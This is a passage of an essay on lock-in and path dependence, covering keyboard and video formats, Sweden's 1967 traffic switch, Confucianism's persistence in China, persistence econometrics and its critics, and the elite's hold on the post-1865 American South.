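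Video recorders are better evidence for their side. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for two years before the rival VHS format arrived in 1977. Buyers benefited from owning the same format as other people, so this lead should have protected Betamax. But the new VHS machines could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax could by then, and outsold it within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. This is compatible with Arthur's model, in which a strong enough preference overcomes a lead, but it contradicts the popular story that VHS won by luck against a better product. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, still lists both QWERTY and VHS as inferior technologies that won.

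The concept of remediable error has its own weakness. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of arranging a switch as part of the cost of switching. If finding out what millions of people want and bringing them together would cost more than they would gain, then on this view there is no error to remedy. That is a fair standard for judging a proposed policy, but it means that the same inferior layout could be an efficient outcome in a country with no government and a remediable error in a country whose government could organise the change cheaply.

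### A laboratory test

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the idea in a 2009 experiment. Participants chose repeatedly between competing products that became more valuable as more participants chose them, and in some sessions the worse product had a head start. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, Hossain and Morgan found no example of participants staying with an inferior product. They concluded that such a trap is possible in theory but poses little danger to real markets.

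The experiment shows that people can abandon a worse product together without anyone directing them. This is evidence against the idea that a product can lock people in just by becoming more useful as more people use it. But the participants could choose again in each round, whereas Arthur's adopters have to keep what they chose. They also had no skill to relearn and didn't have to guess what millions of strangers would do. David blamed QWERTY on the conditions missing from the experiment, so the result applies more to small groups that can switch easily than to large markets.

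### What a coordinator can do

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right shows that a standard can be reversed when one actor can move everyone at once. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, partly because Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, the few vehicles on the road stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until 5 a.m. to drive on.

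Sweden's switch to driving on the right cost about 630 million kronor (roughly $120 million at the time), or about 80 kronor per inhabitant. The money paid for work such as moving signs, rebuilding junctions and fitting buses with doors on the other side. Subsidies to individual drivers could not have achieved the switch, because anyone who changed sides alone would have driven into oncoming traffic. The government moved everyone at once, so drivers kept the advantage of using the same side as everyone else. It therefore had to pay only for the conversion and did not have to compensate drivers for losing that advantage.

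Reversal cost therefore has two parts. One is the conversion itself, such as new signs or hours of retraining, which someone must bear however well people cooperate. The other is getting people to switch together, which can be prohibitively hard for individuals but easy for a state that already has laws, police and a tax system. Companies can also coordinate a switch. In 1886 the railway companies of the American South agreed on a date and moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track to a narrower gauge in about two days. As Puffert points out, a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it, so a company that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

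A government could make schools teach Dvorak's layout in the same way. Sweden had to move all its traffic to the other side of the road at once, but two keyboard layouts could coexist for a generation while older typists retire. However, existing typists who switched would still need the 100 hours of retraining, and the benefit might be a few per cent at most. QWERTY probably survives more because nobody has shown that a change would be worthwhile than because nobody could organise one.

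### The line between soft and hard lock-in

Lock-in is soft if some actor or coalition inside the system could pay the reversal cost, and hard if none could. The difference is often one of degree. When A leads by 1,000 in the worked example, replacing it costs about 250,000. If those who want the change can together raise 300,000, the lock-in is soft. If no actor or coalition in the system could raise more than 200,000, it is hard, even though the mechanism and the preferences are the same. As a technology's lead grows, its lock-in can turn from soft to hard without any distinct event marking the change.

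Other cases of hard lock-in are different in kind, because reversal can't be bought. A people whose language died without leaving any records cannot return to speaking it. The subjects facing the king's army of machines can't bribe the soldiers, and being ten times richer might not help them. Calling the price infinite would hide a practical difference. Reformers who face a large but finite cost can save, recruit allies or wait for conversion to become cheaper, but if no route exists, they need an ability that nobody in the system has.

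The classification can also change over time. A new invention may make an impossible change feasible, and the loss of a coordinator may do the opposite. If Sweden's government had collapsed in 1966, switching to driving on the right would also have required building another authority that drivers would obey.

A low reversal cost does not mean that change is likely, either. The hazard rate, the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next unit of time, also depends on whether anyone with the means to make the change wants it. Sweden's parliament could have followed the referendum result, and later parliaments could have done the same for as long as voters preferred driving on the left.

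## Confucian values in China through changes of dynasty and revolution

Any Chinese emperor could have stopped promoting Confucian learning, just as Sweden's parliament was free to change course after the referendum. Several dynasties came to power by conquest and owed nothing to the scholars who taught it. Yet for most of two thousand years, almost every ruling house came to support it. This makes China a standard example of values that lasted while power repeatedly changed hands. How good an example it is depends on which values lasted and why.

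### From the Qin conquest to the last examination

Confucius taught around 500 BC, and during the wars of the following centuries his followers competed with many other schools. *What is value lock-in*, A Happier World's script for a video based on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, describes the main ones. Confucians urged people to improve themselves, respect their parents and obey their rulers. They judged acts by the relationship between the people involved, so it was wrong for a son to beat his father but not for a father to beat his son. The Mohists, their chief rivals, held that people should care about others as much as about themselves. The Legalists thought people were selfish and needed heavy punishments and a strong state.

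The state of Qin, which followed Legalist advice, conquered the other Chinese states in 221 BC and tried to suppress all schools of thought that competed with Legalism. In 213 BC it ordered the burning of most privately held copies of the Confucian classics. The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after the conquest, but its successor, the Han, took about 70 years to make Confucian learning official. Emperor Wu appointed state teachers of five Confucian classics in 136 BC, and in 124 BC he founded an academy where students could qualify for office by studying them.

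The Han nevertheless kept much of the Qin's system of government, including districts run by officials whom the emperor appointed and could dismiss. So the Qin lost power and its values lost official favour, but many of its institutions survived under officials trained in a rival doctrine.

Confucianism's dominance was interrupted after the Han dynasty fell in AD 220 and China broke up. The Sui dynasty reunited the country in the late sixth century and introduced the civil service examinations, according to ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*. In the centuries between, many rulers preferred Buddhism or Daoism. Emperor Wu of Liang, who ruled the south from 502 to 549, gave himself to a Buddhist monastery several times, and his ministers had to pay to get him back. A Happier World's claim that every dynasty after the Qin embraced Confucianism is therefore too strong.

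The examinations made the tradition much more secure. The economists Shiue and Keller (2024) date them from about 600 to the early 1900s and count them among the world's most enduring institutions. Palladium's *When Elite Persistence Improves Society* (2022) mentions only brief interruptions under Kublai Khan and under the Hongwu Emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368. But the first lasted about four decades in southern China, which held no examinations between 1274 and 1315. Both times, a new regime tried to govern without the examinations and later brought them back. The Qing court abolished them in favour of modern schools in 1905, after a series of defeats by foreign powers.

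### What MacAskill takes from the case

MacAskill presents this history in chapter 4 of his book as a case of value lock-in, in which many doctrines competed and the one that won kept its position for a very long time. In his metaphor of cooling glass, the glass was hot during the Warring States period and set under the Han. The *Short summary of What We Owe the Future* adds that Confucianism began as a relatively obscure school, unexpectedly became influential, and stayed so for over a thousand years. MacAskill worries more that values locked in this century could last even longer.

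The Qin had an army, a clear doctrine and the will to destroy its rivals, but it could not lock in what people believed, even by burning the texts it opposed. The Han had much more success by giving ambitious families a reason to learn the texts it favoured.

It is harder to establish whether the outcome was path dependent. Early events mattered a great deal if a slightly different war would have left China Mohist for two thousand years. But a large agrarian empire may have been likely to adopt some doctrine of obedience and family duty whichever school won. *Annals of Counterfactual Han*, an essay on the website LessWrong, says that Han ideology likened the state to a father and the citizens to his children. Any emperor would find that idea convenient, and later emperors might have adapted Mohism to serve the same purpose.

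The case also counts as lock-in only on some definitions. It lasted long enough to meet a standard of centuries or millennia, but Finnveden and colleagues require millions of years for global value lock-in. It was also local, since other countries developed different institutions. Their military power eventually gave the Qing court a reason to copy those institutions.

### The same name over different doctrines

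A student at the Han academy and a candidate in the last examinations would both have called Confucius their master, but they had learned different doctrines. The main change came from the movement now known as Neo-Confucianism, above all from the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200). Partly in response to Buddhism, he explained morality through a theory of the universe in which each thing has a "principle" that makes it what it is. He also rearranged the *Great Learning*, one of the classics, and wrote a passage to replace one he thought was missing.

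The government banned Zhu Xi's teaching as "false learning" during his lifetime. In 1313 the Mongol rulers of China made his commentaries the standard for the examinations, and they remained so until 1905. In 1394 the Hongwu Emperor had 85 passages cut from the *Mencius*, a Confucian classic, because he disliked what they implied about the limits of a ruler's authority. His successors restored them a couple of decades later.

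As with the Great Wall, whether Confucian values persisted depends on how precisely one describes them. Official honour for Confucius lasted, with gaps, for about two thousand years, while Zhu Xi's interpretation was the official one for about six hundred. But more specific values don't always disappear sooner. The Tang dynasty's legal code of 653 made beheading the punishment for a son who beat his father, and the Qing code still did so in the nineteenth century. This very specific rule outlasted several theories of why people should follow it, although a law shows what the state enforced and not necessarily what families believed.

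If a value is described very broadly, finding it in China is weak evidence that the Han locked it in. Respect for parents, for example, is common in societies where people have never read Confucius. A useful description has to be narrow enough that China could easily have lacked the value if another school had won.

The continued use of the name "Confucianism" does not by itself show that the same values have lasted. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* proposes a "digitalized Confucianism" that keeps only "minimal fidelity" to what the early Confucians intended. If this counts as the same set of values, almost any doctrine could survive forever as long as people kept using its name.

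### How families and schools passed the values on

For thirteen centuries, anyone who wanted office had to study the Confucian texts whether or not they believed them, so it is difficult to separate Confucian values from the examinations in this period. Huang (2023), in *The Exam that Broke Society*, argues that the system drew the country's best talent into serving the state, at the expense of independent thought. He describes preparation as sheer memorisation of some 400,000 characters, mainly from the Confucian classics. "Sheer" is an exaggeration, since candidates in the provincial examinations under the last two dynasties also had to write five essays on policy, but nobody could pass without knowing the classics extremely well.

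Chen, Kung and Ma (2015), in *Institutions, Culture, and Human Capital in the Long Run*, cite estimates that the gentry, who held degrees from the imperial examinations, made up 2% of the population in the nineteenth century and received 24% of the income, or about 16 times as much per person as commoners on average. Only the highest degree, the jinshi, guaranteed office, and about 38% of those who held it came from families with no earlier success in the examinations. Families outside the elite therefore had good reason to make their sons study too.

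Rewards on this scale could have kept Confucian teaching going even if nobody believed it. As with deference to a ruler, the test of belief is whether people would have continued without the incentive, in this case the hope of office. Until 1905 they rarely had to choose between Confucian teaching and their hopes of office.

A simple model shows why schooling matters so much over long periods. Let x be the share of people who hold some value, h the chance that their children keep it, and s the chance that other children acquire it at school. In the next generation the share is

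hx + s(1 − x)

Suppose h is 0.9 and there is no schooling, so s is 0. After four generations, about the time since 1905, 66% of the original share is left, and after eighty, roughly the time since the Han, 0.02% is left. Even families that pass on their values quite reliably would lose them almost completely over two thousand years.

Now suppose schools persuade half of the other children, so that s is 0.5. The share settles at s/(1 − h + s), or about 83%, and stays there while the schools remain open. If the schools then close, it falls to 55% after four generations and 36% after eight. Four generations after the closure, most people would still hold the value, and an observer could easily mistake slow decline for permanence. Nobody knows the true rates, and children also learn from neighbours and employers, but a value that survives for a century after its schools close could still eventually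 disappear.

Families can recover better than places after a regime falls. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) used genealogies from central China to follow married couples and their descendants through the violent end of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Elite families lost influence at first, but their descendants recovered it under the Qing, while the worst-hit regions suffered lasting damage. Families more exposed to the destruction also passed on more strongly the habit of preparing for the examinations. VoxChina reports that the 2024 version covered about 1,600 family lines over five generations, and that from the third generation onwards, descendants of families from the exposed areas were more likely than others to reach the elite.

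Shiue and Keller's 2024 paper attributes the difference between regions and families to migration. Those who left after the disaster tended to be younger and better off, and they invested heavily in the skills that led to elite careers. A study that tracked only regions would have missed their recovery. But the Qing kept the examinations, so these families were passing on a strategy that was still rewarded, and their success can't show whether the values would have survived without the reward.

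### Schooling a century after the examinations

The abolition of the civil examinations in 1905 gives a better test. In *Long live keju! The persistent effects of China's civil examination system* (2020), Chen, Kung and Ma studied 278 prefectures, the administrative areas above the county. They compared the number of people in each who earned the jinshi degree between about 1368 and 1905, relative to population, with the average years of schooling in 2010. They estimate that doubling the density of degree holders leads to 8.5% more schooling, or roughly nine extra months on an average of about 8.7 years.

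Prefectures with many degree holders may have had other advantages, such as better land or government. In the 2015 version of the study, adding controls for geography, historical prosperity and present income cut the estimated association with schooling by about 70%.

To isolate the effect of the examinations, Chen and colleagues looked for something that had helped candidates in the past but should not directly affect schooling now. They chose distance from pine and bamboo, which printers used to make ink and paper. Candidates needed reference books, which were expensive to transport, so living near a printing centre helped. By the end of the nineteenth century, Western presses had replaced the old technology and Shanghai had replaced the old centres. If distance from pine and bamboo affects modern schooling only through past success in the examinations, they could use it to estimate the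 effect of that success. HKU Business School's *Beyond the Butterfly Effect* gives the estimate before this correction as 6.9%, so the correction raised it.

They attribute the effect to several channels, including culture passed down in families, schools and other educational facilities, social connections and, to a lesser extent, political elites. Two findings in the 2015 version concern culture in particular. Families whose surname had produced more degree holders in a prefecture had more schooling, even after allowing for the prefecture's overall success. The effect was also smaller where there had been more mass fighting during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against traditional culture and supposed class enemies that Mao Zedong launched in 1966. This suggests that violence can weaken a centuries-old habit within a few years.

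However, what survived may not be Confucian. Modern Chinese schools teach mathematics and science, and the effect was stronger where education brings higher earnings. Parents who want a degree for their child may be continuing a respect for learning, or they may just be responding to the labour market, which they know more about than their neighbours do.

Studies of business activity give mixed evidence about the kind of culture the examinations left behind. *Understanding the long-term effects of Keju* (Li and Wang, 2022) found that people in prefectures with many past degree holders are less likely to become entrepreneurs. The Yale economist Xiangyu Shi found in 2024 that the examinations promote innovation and new businesses today. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of enterprise. But if the same history can explain both more business and less, it is poor evidence that any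 particular attitude to business has persisted.

### The grandchildren of the old elite

After 1949 the Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to poorer households. During the Cultural Revolution it closed universities and persecuted people from "bad" class backgrounds. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these policies had ended the advantages of the old elite. It combined archival records with modern census and household survey data, and compared people by their grandparents' position before the revolution.

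The revolutions made the population economically more equal in the short run, but the old pattern then returned. People with elite grandparents now earn about 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. They are also less averse to inequality, more individualistic, more favourable to markets and more likely to think hard work leads to success.

This is strong evidence that families can pass something on after losing their land and legal privileges, but weaker evidence that Confucian values persisted. Individualism fits poorly with a doctrine of duty to parents and rulers, and people who earn more may favour markets because they have benefited from them. Some families may also have come to distrust egalitarian politics because of how the state treated their grandparents, in which case the revolution created an attitude that seems to predate it.

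The surviving advantage is also far smaller than the old one, at 16% compared with an income 16 times as high. The comparison is rough, because the nineteenth-century gentry and the landlords of the 1940s were overlapping but not identical groups. The revolutions removed most of the inequality between the groups but did not reverse it.

### Kelly's criticism and the answers to it

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that much research like that of Chen and colleagues may be finding patterns in noise. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, in the past and in the present, so a map of any historical variable has a good chance of matching a map of any modern one. Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrate this in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" value, making neighbours similar on each but keeping the two values unrelated.

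Economists usually call a result significant if the estimated effect is more than about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. With independent observations, unrelated variables should pass this test about 5% of the time. In the simulation they passed it 38% of the time, and 8% of the estimates were more than four times their standard error. Because neighbouring towns mostly provide the same information, the 250 towns provided about as much evidence on the average value as 12 independent towns.

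Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 studies from leading journals. In one check, they replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that had a similar spatial pattern. A sound method should find an effect of this noise about 5% of the time, but the median rate for the original studies' methods was 27%. They also developed a stricter procedure, which controls flexibly for location and divides the map into a few large blocks to estimate uncertainty. Under this procedure, only two of the 30 main results remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. Kelly's earlier *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied simpler checks to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by over half.

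Neither of the Chinese studies is among the 30, but the criticism could well apply to Chen and colleagues' study. In their 2015 version, the main estimate after controls is about 2.5 times its standard error, a level that unrelated variables often reached in the simulation. Using distance from printing materials may not solve the problem either, because distance from bamboo varies gradually across the map, as do many other things that affect schooling. Chen and colleagues controlled for some geography, including distance from the coast, so only a new test on their data could show how much of the effect would remain.

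Conley and Kelly reran only one leading regression from each study and did not try to disprove any individual finding. They note that different controls can greatly change the result. An effect that is no longer significant may still exist, because the data may be too repetitive to measure it.

It is better to compare families within the same place, because regional patterns can't explain the differences between them. The surname result comes from such a comparison, and it supports the idea that families passed on a commitment to education. Alesina and colleagues classify people by their grandparents' status, so their main finding doesn't depend on matching historical regions to modern ones, though members of the old elite may still be concentrated in certain areas. Family comparisons also have a weakness, because parents pass on connections, knowledge and genes along with values.

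### Support from rulers and survival without it

Confucian learning returned after five major changes of dynasty between the Sui and the Qing. This is stronger evidence of durability than thirteen quiet centuries would have been, but the five upheavals weren't independent tests. Each new dynasty had to govern a huge population, and an examination in texts that recommended obedience gave it trained officials and a claim to legitimacy. The values outlasted individual rulers largely because successive rulers wanted the same things from them. The lock-in was always soft for the throne, which could end the examinations by decree, as the Qing court did once it decided that it needed engineers and modern soldiers more.

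The evidence that Confucian values last without official support is much weaker. An emphasis on education has probably survived in some families for a century, through a revolution that tried to break those families' influence. Confucianism has not survived as the state's creed, and nobody has shown that its finer doctrines still guide many people's lives.

Confucianism's recent revival is also ambiguous evidence that its values persisted. A Happier World says that Confucianism remained popular while the Communist Party suppressed it. Some families surely kept its customs, but a government or a school can also take up Confucius again from books, for its own reasons. The Qin's burning of the classics failed partly because scholars had hidden or memorised them. As long as copies exist, people can revive a value that no living person holds, and it may then look much like one that people never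 stopped holding.

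## The American South after 1865, where the law changed and the elite stayed

In the American South after the Civil War, the laws changed more than the rulers did. This is nearly the reverse of China, where a body of teaching outlasted one ruling house after another. Slavery, which had supplied about half the wealth of white southerners, ended in 1865. Five years later the Constitution forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Yet in 1900 white landowners still dominated much of the region, while most Black southerners worked other people's land and very few could vote.

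To explain this, economists distinguish de jure power, which the law or constitution assigns, such as a vote or a veto, from de facto power, which rests on wealth, organisation or force. A landlord has only one vote de jure, but he may control fifty de facto if he can evict his tenants for voting the wrong way.

### From abolition to the Voting Rights Act

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery four years after Congress had approved the Corwin Amendment, which was meant to protect slavery permanently. Almost no slaveholders received compensation, but most kept their land. Congressman George Washington Julian asked what use abolition would be "if the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain". Some politicians wanted to divide the large estates into forty-acre plots for the people who had worked them, but President Andrew Johnson blocked the idea.

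In 1865 Alabama's legislature passed a "Black Code" that banned vagrancy and "enticing" workers away from their employers. Both laws made it harder for freed people to look for better pay. Congress responded to such laws in 1867 by putting most of the defeated states under military rule and requiring them to let Black men vote. While federal troops remained, Black men voted in large numbers and won seats in state legislatures and in Congress.

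Planters tried to keep freed people working in supervised gangs, as under slavery. Many freed people refused to sign contracts on those terms, and the two sides settled on sharecropping, in which a family farmed its own plot and gave the landowner a share of the crop. The historian Jonathan Wiener calls this a major concession by the planters. They had to make it because they couldn't pick the cotton themselves. Rulers who no longer needed human workers or supporters would not have this weakness.

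Planters also used force. Wiener describes how the Ku Klux Klan terrorised Black workers to keep them on the plantations. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the South's remaining Republican governments. From 1890 southern states adopted new constitutions and laws that used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from Black citizens. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900.

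This lasted until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended literacy tests in the places with the worst records and let federal officials register voters there. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in roughly two years.

In the 2007 lecture *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that we can't explain this kind of persistence by comparing it to the QWERTY keyboard. Typists have kept the same layout because changing it is disruptive. Southerners changed their institutions several times in forty years, with enormous disruption, and each new set still left landowners with a cheap workforce that had little say in government.

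### Why an elite may spend more after losing legal power

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, built a model of how this could happen. They published a revised version two years later. It has a small elite that owns the land and a large number of citizens who work. In each period the two groups compete for control, and their strengths are

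elite's power = φ × total spending by the elite

citizens' power = ω + η

Here φ is the amount of power each unit of spending buys, whether through bribes, control of a party or armed men. The number ω varies at random because nobody can predict how well a large population will organise. The number η is the citizens' legal advantage in a democracy, and is zero otherwise. The elite wins if its power at least equals the citizens'. The winner decides whether wages are competitive or repressed in this period, and whether the next period is democratic.

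The 2006 paper assumes that only the elite can spend money on power, because citizens are too numerous to organise contributions. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) let both groups spend and derive the same result. Each member of a small elite has far more to gain from controlling wages than each citizen does, so if there are enough citizens, none contributes.

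An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten families employ a thousand workers, and repressing wages moves 1,600 a year from the workers to the families, so each family gains 160 and each worker loses 1.6. Each unit of spending buys one unit of power, and for now everyone considers only the current year. If the elite's power is x, the citizens win with probability 10/(20 + x) without democracy and 10/(12 + x) with it, because democracy adds 8 to their strength.

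Without democracy, the families spend 2 each, which gives them 20 units of power and a 75% chance of winning. One more unit would raise that chance by about 1/160, which is worth 1 to a family and costs 1, so no family wants to spend more. A worker who spent 1 against them would gain only about 0.01, so no worker will do it alone. That 1 unit of spending would gain the thousand workers about 10 in total, so a union that could make them all contribute would enter the contest.

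Now the country becomes a democracy.

| | No democracy | Democracy, before the elite responds | Democracy, after it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per elite family | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Value to a family of one more unit | 1 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Elite's chance of winning | 75% | 69% | 75% |

At first the reform lowers the elite's chance of winning to 69%. But the contest is now closer, so an extra unit of power is more likely to decide it and is worth more than it costs. The families keep spending until the value of another unit falls back to 1, which happens when their chance of winning is 75% again. In general, each of M families spends η/(φM) more in a democracy, exactly enough to cancel the citizens' legal advantage.

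Acemoglu and Robinson use "invariance" to describe the result that repressed wages are equally likely with and without democracy, even though workers gain real legal power under democracy. Democracy can even be more wasteful, because the elite spends more to get the same outcome.

Invariance means that the odds are the same under both regimes. It differs from lock-in because those odds may not strongly favour any outcome. In the example, the elite wins in three years out of four, so the chance of ten repressive years in a row is under 6%. To have an even chance of repressing wages in all 88 years from 1877 to 1965, the elite would need about a 99.2% chance of winning each year. The model shows how an elite can cancel a legal reform, but keeping the same institutions for a century requires a much higher chance of winning each year.

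### Where the result breaks down

The exact cancellation depends on strong assumptions. Spending must buy the elite as much power in a democracy as it would without one, and each unit of power must cost the same however many the elite has already bought. Democracy must add a fixed amount to the citizens' strength. The elite must also gain enough from repression to make the spending worthwhile under both regimes. If each further unit of power costs more than the last, the elite makes up only part of the power it lost.

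In another odd result from the 2008 article, a stronger legal advantage for the citizens can make the elite families more likely to win if those families care about the future, because defeat would mean paying more in the next period. In the example, if the families value next year at 90% of this year, their chance of winning rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A very large legal advantage can make the elite give up. In the example, again ignoring the future, no family gains by fighting alone if the advantage is above 100, so democracy lasts if each family expects the other nine to spend nothing. But if each expects the others to pay their share, all ten may still find fighting worthwhile. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that whether a democracy becomes secure may depend on such expectations.

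They also change the assumptions. Suppose democracy makes it harder to use private armies or buy politicians, so that each unit of spending buys half as much power as before. The ten families then spend about 3.3 each, more than in either regime in the table, but win only 65% of the time. Legal reform now has a lasting effect, because a country that is democratic this year is more likely to be democratic next year. The 2006 paper gets a similar pattern by making economic institutions costly to change. If a democratic government has already freed the labour market, a returning elite has to bear that cost to restore the old system.

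A further extension of the model assumes that a democracy is harder to overthrow than to influence. The elite then has two reasons to invest in power under democracy, since it may gain control of wages and, with a bigger victory, restore the old regime. Under some conditions it invests so much that wages are more likely to be repressed under democracy than under the old regime. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy". Citizens still prefer it to the old regime as long as it gives them enough other benefits, such as public services for their own neighbourhoods.

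Their lecture gives Colombia as an example. The Liberal and Conservative parties first competed for the presidency in 1850 and dominated Colombian politics for well over a century. When a new left-wing party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in the national legislature in 1986, more than 500 of its members were murdered and the party was wiped out within about two years. The lecture also traces 48 Central American presidents back to one sixteenth-century conquistador. This is weaker evidence, because after four centuries he probably had many descendants who were never president.

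The South fits captured democracy best between 1877 and about 1890, when planters and their allies controlled the state governments even though Black men could still legally vote and many did. The elite then used its de facto power to change state law, as the winner does in the basic model. By 1900 this had given it most of the de jure power in the region too, although the federal ban on racial discrimination in voting was still formally in force.

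The model treats citizens as one group with one interest, which fits the South less well. White people were the majority in most southern states, so planters needed poorer white men to support them or stay away from the polls. Many of these men supported taking the vote from their Black neighbours, and the poll tax then kept some of these white men from voting too. Much of the population held white supremacy as a value, which gave planters support they would otherwise have had to buy.

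### What slaveholding families lost and regained

Abolition is an unusually good test of whether an elite family can stay elite after losing its wealth. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves.

In a working-paper version of the same study, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) matched people across censuses by name, age and state of birth. They followed about 200,000 heads of household from 1860 to 1870, about 350,000 sons from 1860 to 1900, and about 130,000 grandsons to 1940. They could find only about a third of the slaveholders directly, so they also used surnames. For example, a Barksdale was likely to own more slaves than a Bentley. A household counted as having a slaveholding surname if people of that name in its county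 owned more slaves than was typical there.

Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile. Near the top, households with surnames common among slaveholders ended the decade with about 14% less wealth than others that had started equally rich. The gap must have been larger for actual slaveholders, because a surname is only a rough guide to who owned slaves.

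The published article reports that the sons had "almost entirely recovered" by 1900 and that the grandsons had "completely converged" with their peers by 1940. Earlier versions made bolder claims. An undated one by Ager, Boustan and Eriksson dated the sons' recovery to as early as 1880. The 2019 paper reported that the sons had caught up with or even overtaken similar men by 1900, and that the grandsons were ahead in schooling and white-collar work by 1940. In every version, the losses did not hold these families back for long.

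It is hard to know how complete the recovery was by 1900, because that year's census did not record wealth. Ager and colleagues estimated each man's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. Two farmers in the same county therefore get the same figure, even if one owned a thousand acres and the other fifty. If slaveholders' sons stayed in the same occupations as their peers but owned less, these estimates would not show the difference.

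Ager and colleagues think social connections are the most likely explanation for the recovery. Skill in running a plantation explains it poorly, because families in towns and the sons of small slaveholders also recovered. They found that slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of slaveholders who had lost less. But the census did not give wives' maiden names, so they had to infer a wife's background from her first name, age and state of birth, which indicates what kind of family such women usually came from but can't identify any particular father-in-law. A good marriage may also have resulted from recovery rather than caused it. In their 2019 paper, they claimed that social networks "facilitated" the recovery, but in the published article they say only that marriage networks and elite connections "may have aided" it.

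The study also compares rich white families only with other rich white families. All of them could employ cheap Black labour, so the study can't show how far political control protected their wealth. The slaveholders' descendants regained their rank in a region that had become much poorer. In 1870 wealthy southerners, including those unlikely to have owned slaves, had at least 50% less wealth than northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the fathers' loss remained among their sons in 1900, and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

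### The same families, the same class or the same labour system

Wiener's study of western Alabama supports the view that the same families remained in the elite. Of 25 leading planters in 1870, 18 came from families that had belonged to the elite in 1860. John Walton of Marengo County reported land worth $250,000 in 1860 and only $50,000 in 1870, but he was still one of the 25.

However, more than half of the families in Wiener's 1860 elite lost their place during the next decade. Turnover had been almost as high before the war, so this doesn't show that the war destroyed them. Of the 236 elite families in 1850, 110 kept their position through the 1850s, and 101 of the 236 in 1860 kept theirs through the 1860s. The elite lasted with its usual rate of turnover, which is perhaps all one can expect of any elite over a few generations.

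C. Vann Woodward, the leading historian of the post-war South in the mid-twentieth century, thought that the old ruling class had fallen. He cited a study of 254 southern industrialists, about 80% of whom came from families that had not owned slaves. But only 21% of white southern households had owned slaves in 1860. Slaveholding families therefore produced about their share of the new industrialists, though they didn't dominate industry as they had dominated the plantations.

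Even where a family stayed rich, its interests could change. The economic historian Gavin Wright says the planters turned from "laborlords" into landlords. Before the war, their main asset was the people they owned, whom they could move to wherever their labour earned most, so they had little reason to pay for local railways and towns. Afterwards their wealth was in land, which they could not move. But they still wanted cheap labour. Wright notes that in the 1930s, while the low-wage economy lasted, southern members of Congress didn't use their considerable power to bring new federal projects to the region.

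The labour system is the hardest of the three to judge. Sharecropping differed from slavery in the ways that mattered most to the people in it. Nobody could legally sell a sharecropper or his children, and a family could leave a bad landlord when debts and threats allowed it. But a broader description, a farm economy that relied on poorly paid workers with little education and few other jobs to go to, fits the South in both 1850 and 1930. In 1900 nearly all states outside the South required children to attend school, but Kentucky was the only southern state that did. Average income in the South was about 70% of the national average before the war and about half from the war until the 1940s.

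Poverty alone is not evidence of elite power. Ager and colleagues attribute the region's long decline relative to the North mainly to falling productivity in southern farming and the rapid growth of northern manufacturing. Planters helped keep southern labour cheap, but these changes would have made the South relatively poorer whoever governed it.

### What changed in 1965

By 1965 the old labour system was already disappearing. Black southerners had been leaving in large numbers since the 1940s, and by the end of the 1950s machines picked half the crop in the main cotton states. Acemoglu and Robinson leave open whether landowners became willing to let workers go because they had machines, or bought machines because workers were leaving. Either way, controlling labour was now worth less to landowners. In the numerical example, if the gain to each family falls from 160 to 90, the elite's chance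 of winning drops from 75% to 67% under both regimes.

The Voting Rights Act enforced a ban on racial discrimination in voting that had been in the Constitution for 95 years. It took away the methods local officials had used to evade the ban, and it put federal power behind Black voters, as the army had done after the Civil War. In the model, citizens seldom organise in large enough numbers to make the old order hard to defend, but the civil rights movement had done so. The Act ended a system of political exclusion, but it didn't redistribute any land, so it didn't undo the inequality of wealth that had come with that system.

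Whether the earlier order was locked in depends partly on whether one considers a single state or the whole country. Black people in Mississippi in 1900 had almost no votes and little money, and they faced both the state government and mob violence. For them the lock-in was hard, because nothing they could do at a bearable risk would have changed the state's laws. In the United States as a whole it was soft, because Congress could have enforced the Constitution at any time, though for decades it chose not to.

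The order may have been locked in for a time even though it eventually ended. An institution with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 41% chance of lasting 88 years and a 13% chance of lasting two hundred. Someone who said in 1900 that Black disfranchisement was locked in for the next decade could have been right, but the same claim about the next two centuries would have been wrong even on the evidence available then. The yearly chance of ending probably also changed over time. It must have been much higher in 1960 than in 1900, because by 1960 landowners needed fewer workers and millions of Black southerners had moved to states where they could vote.

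## Written constitutions, permanence on paper and the odds of lasting

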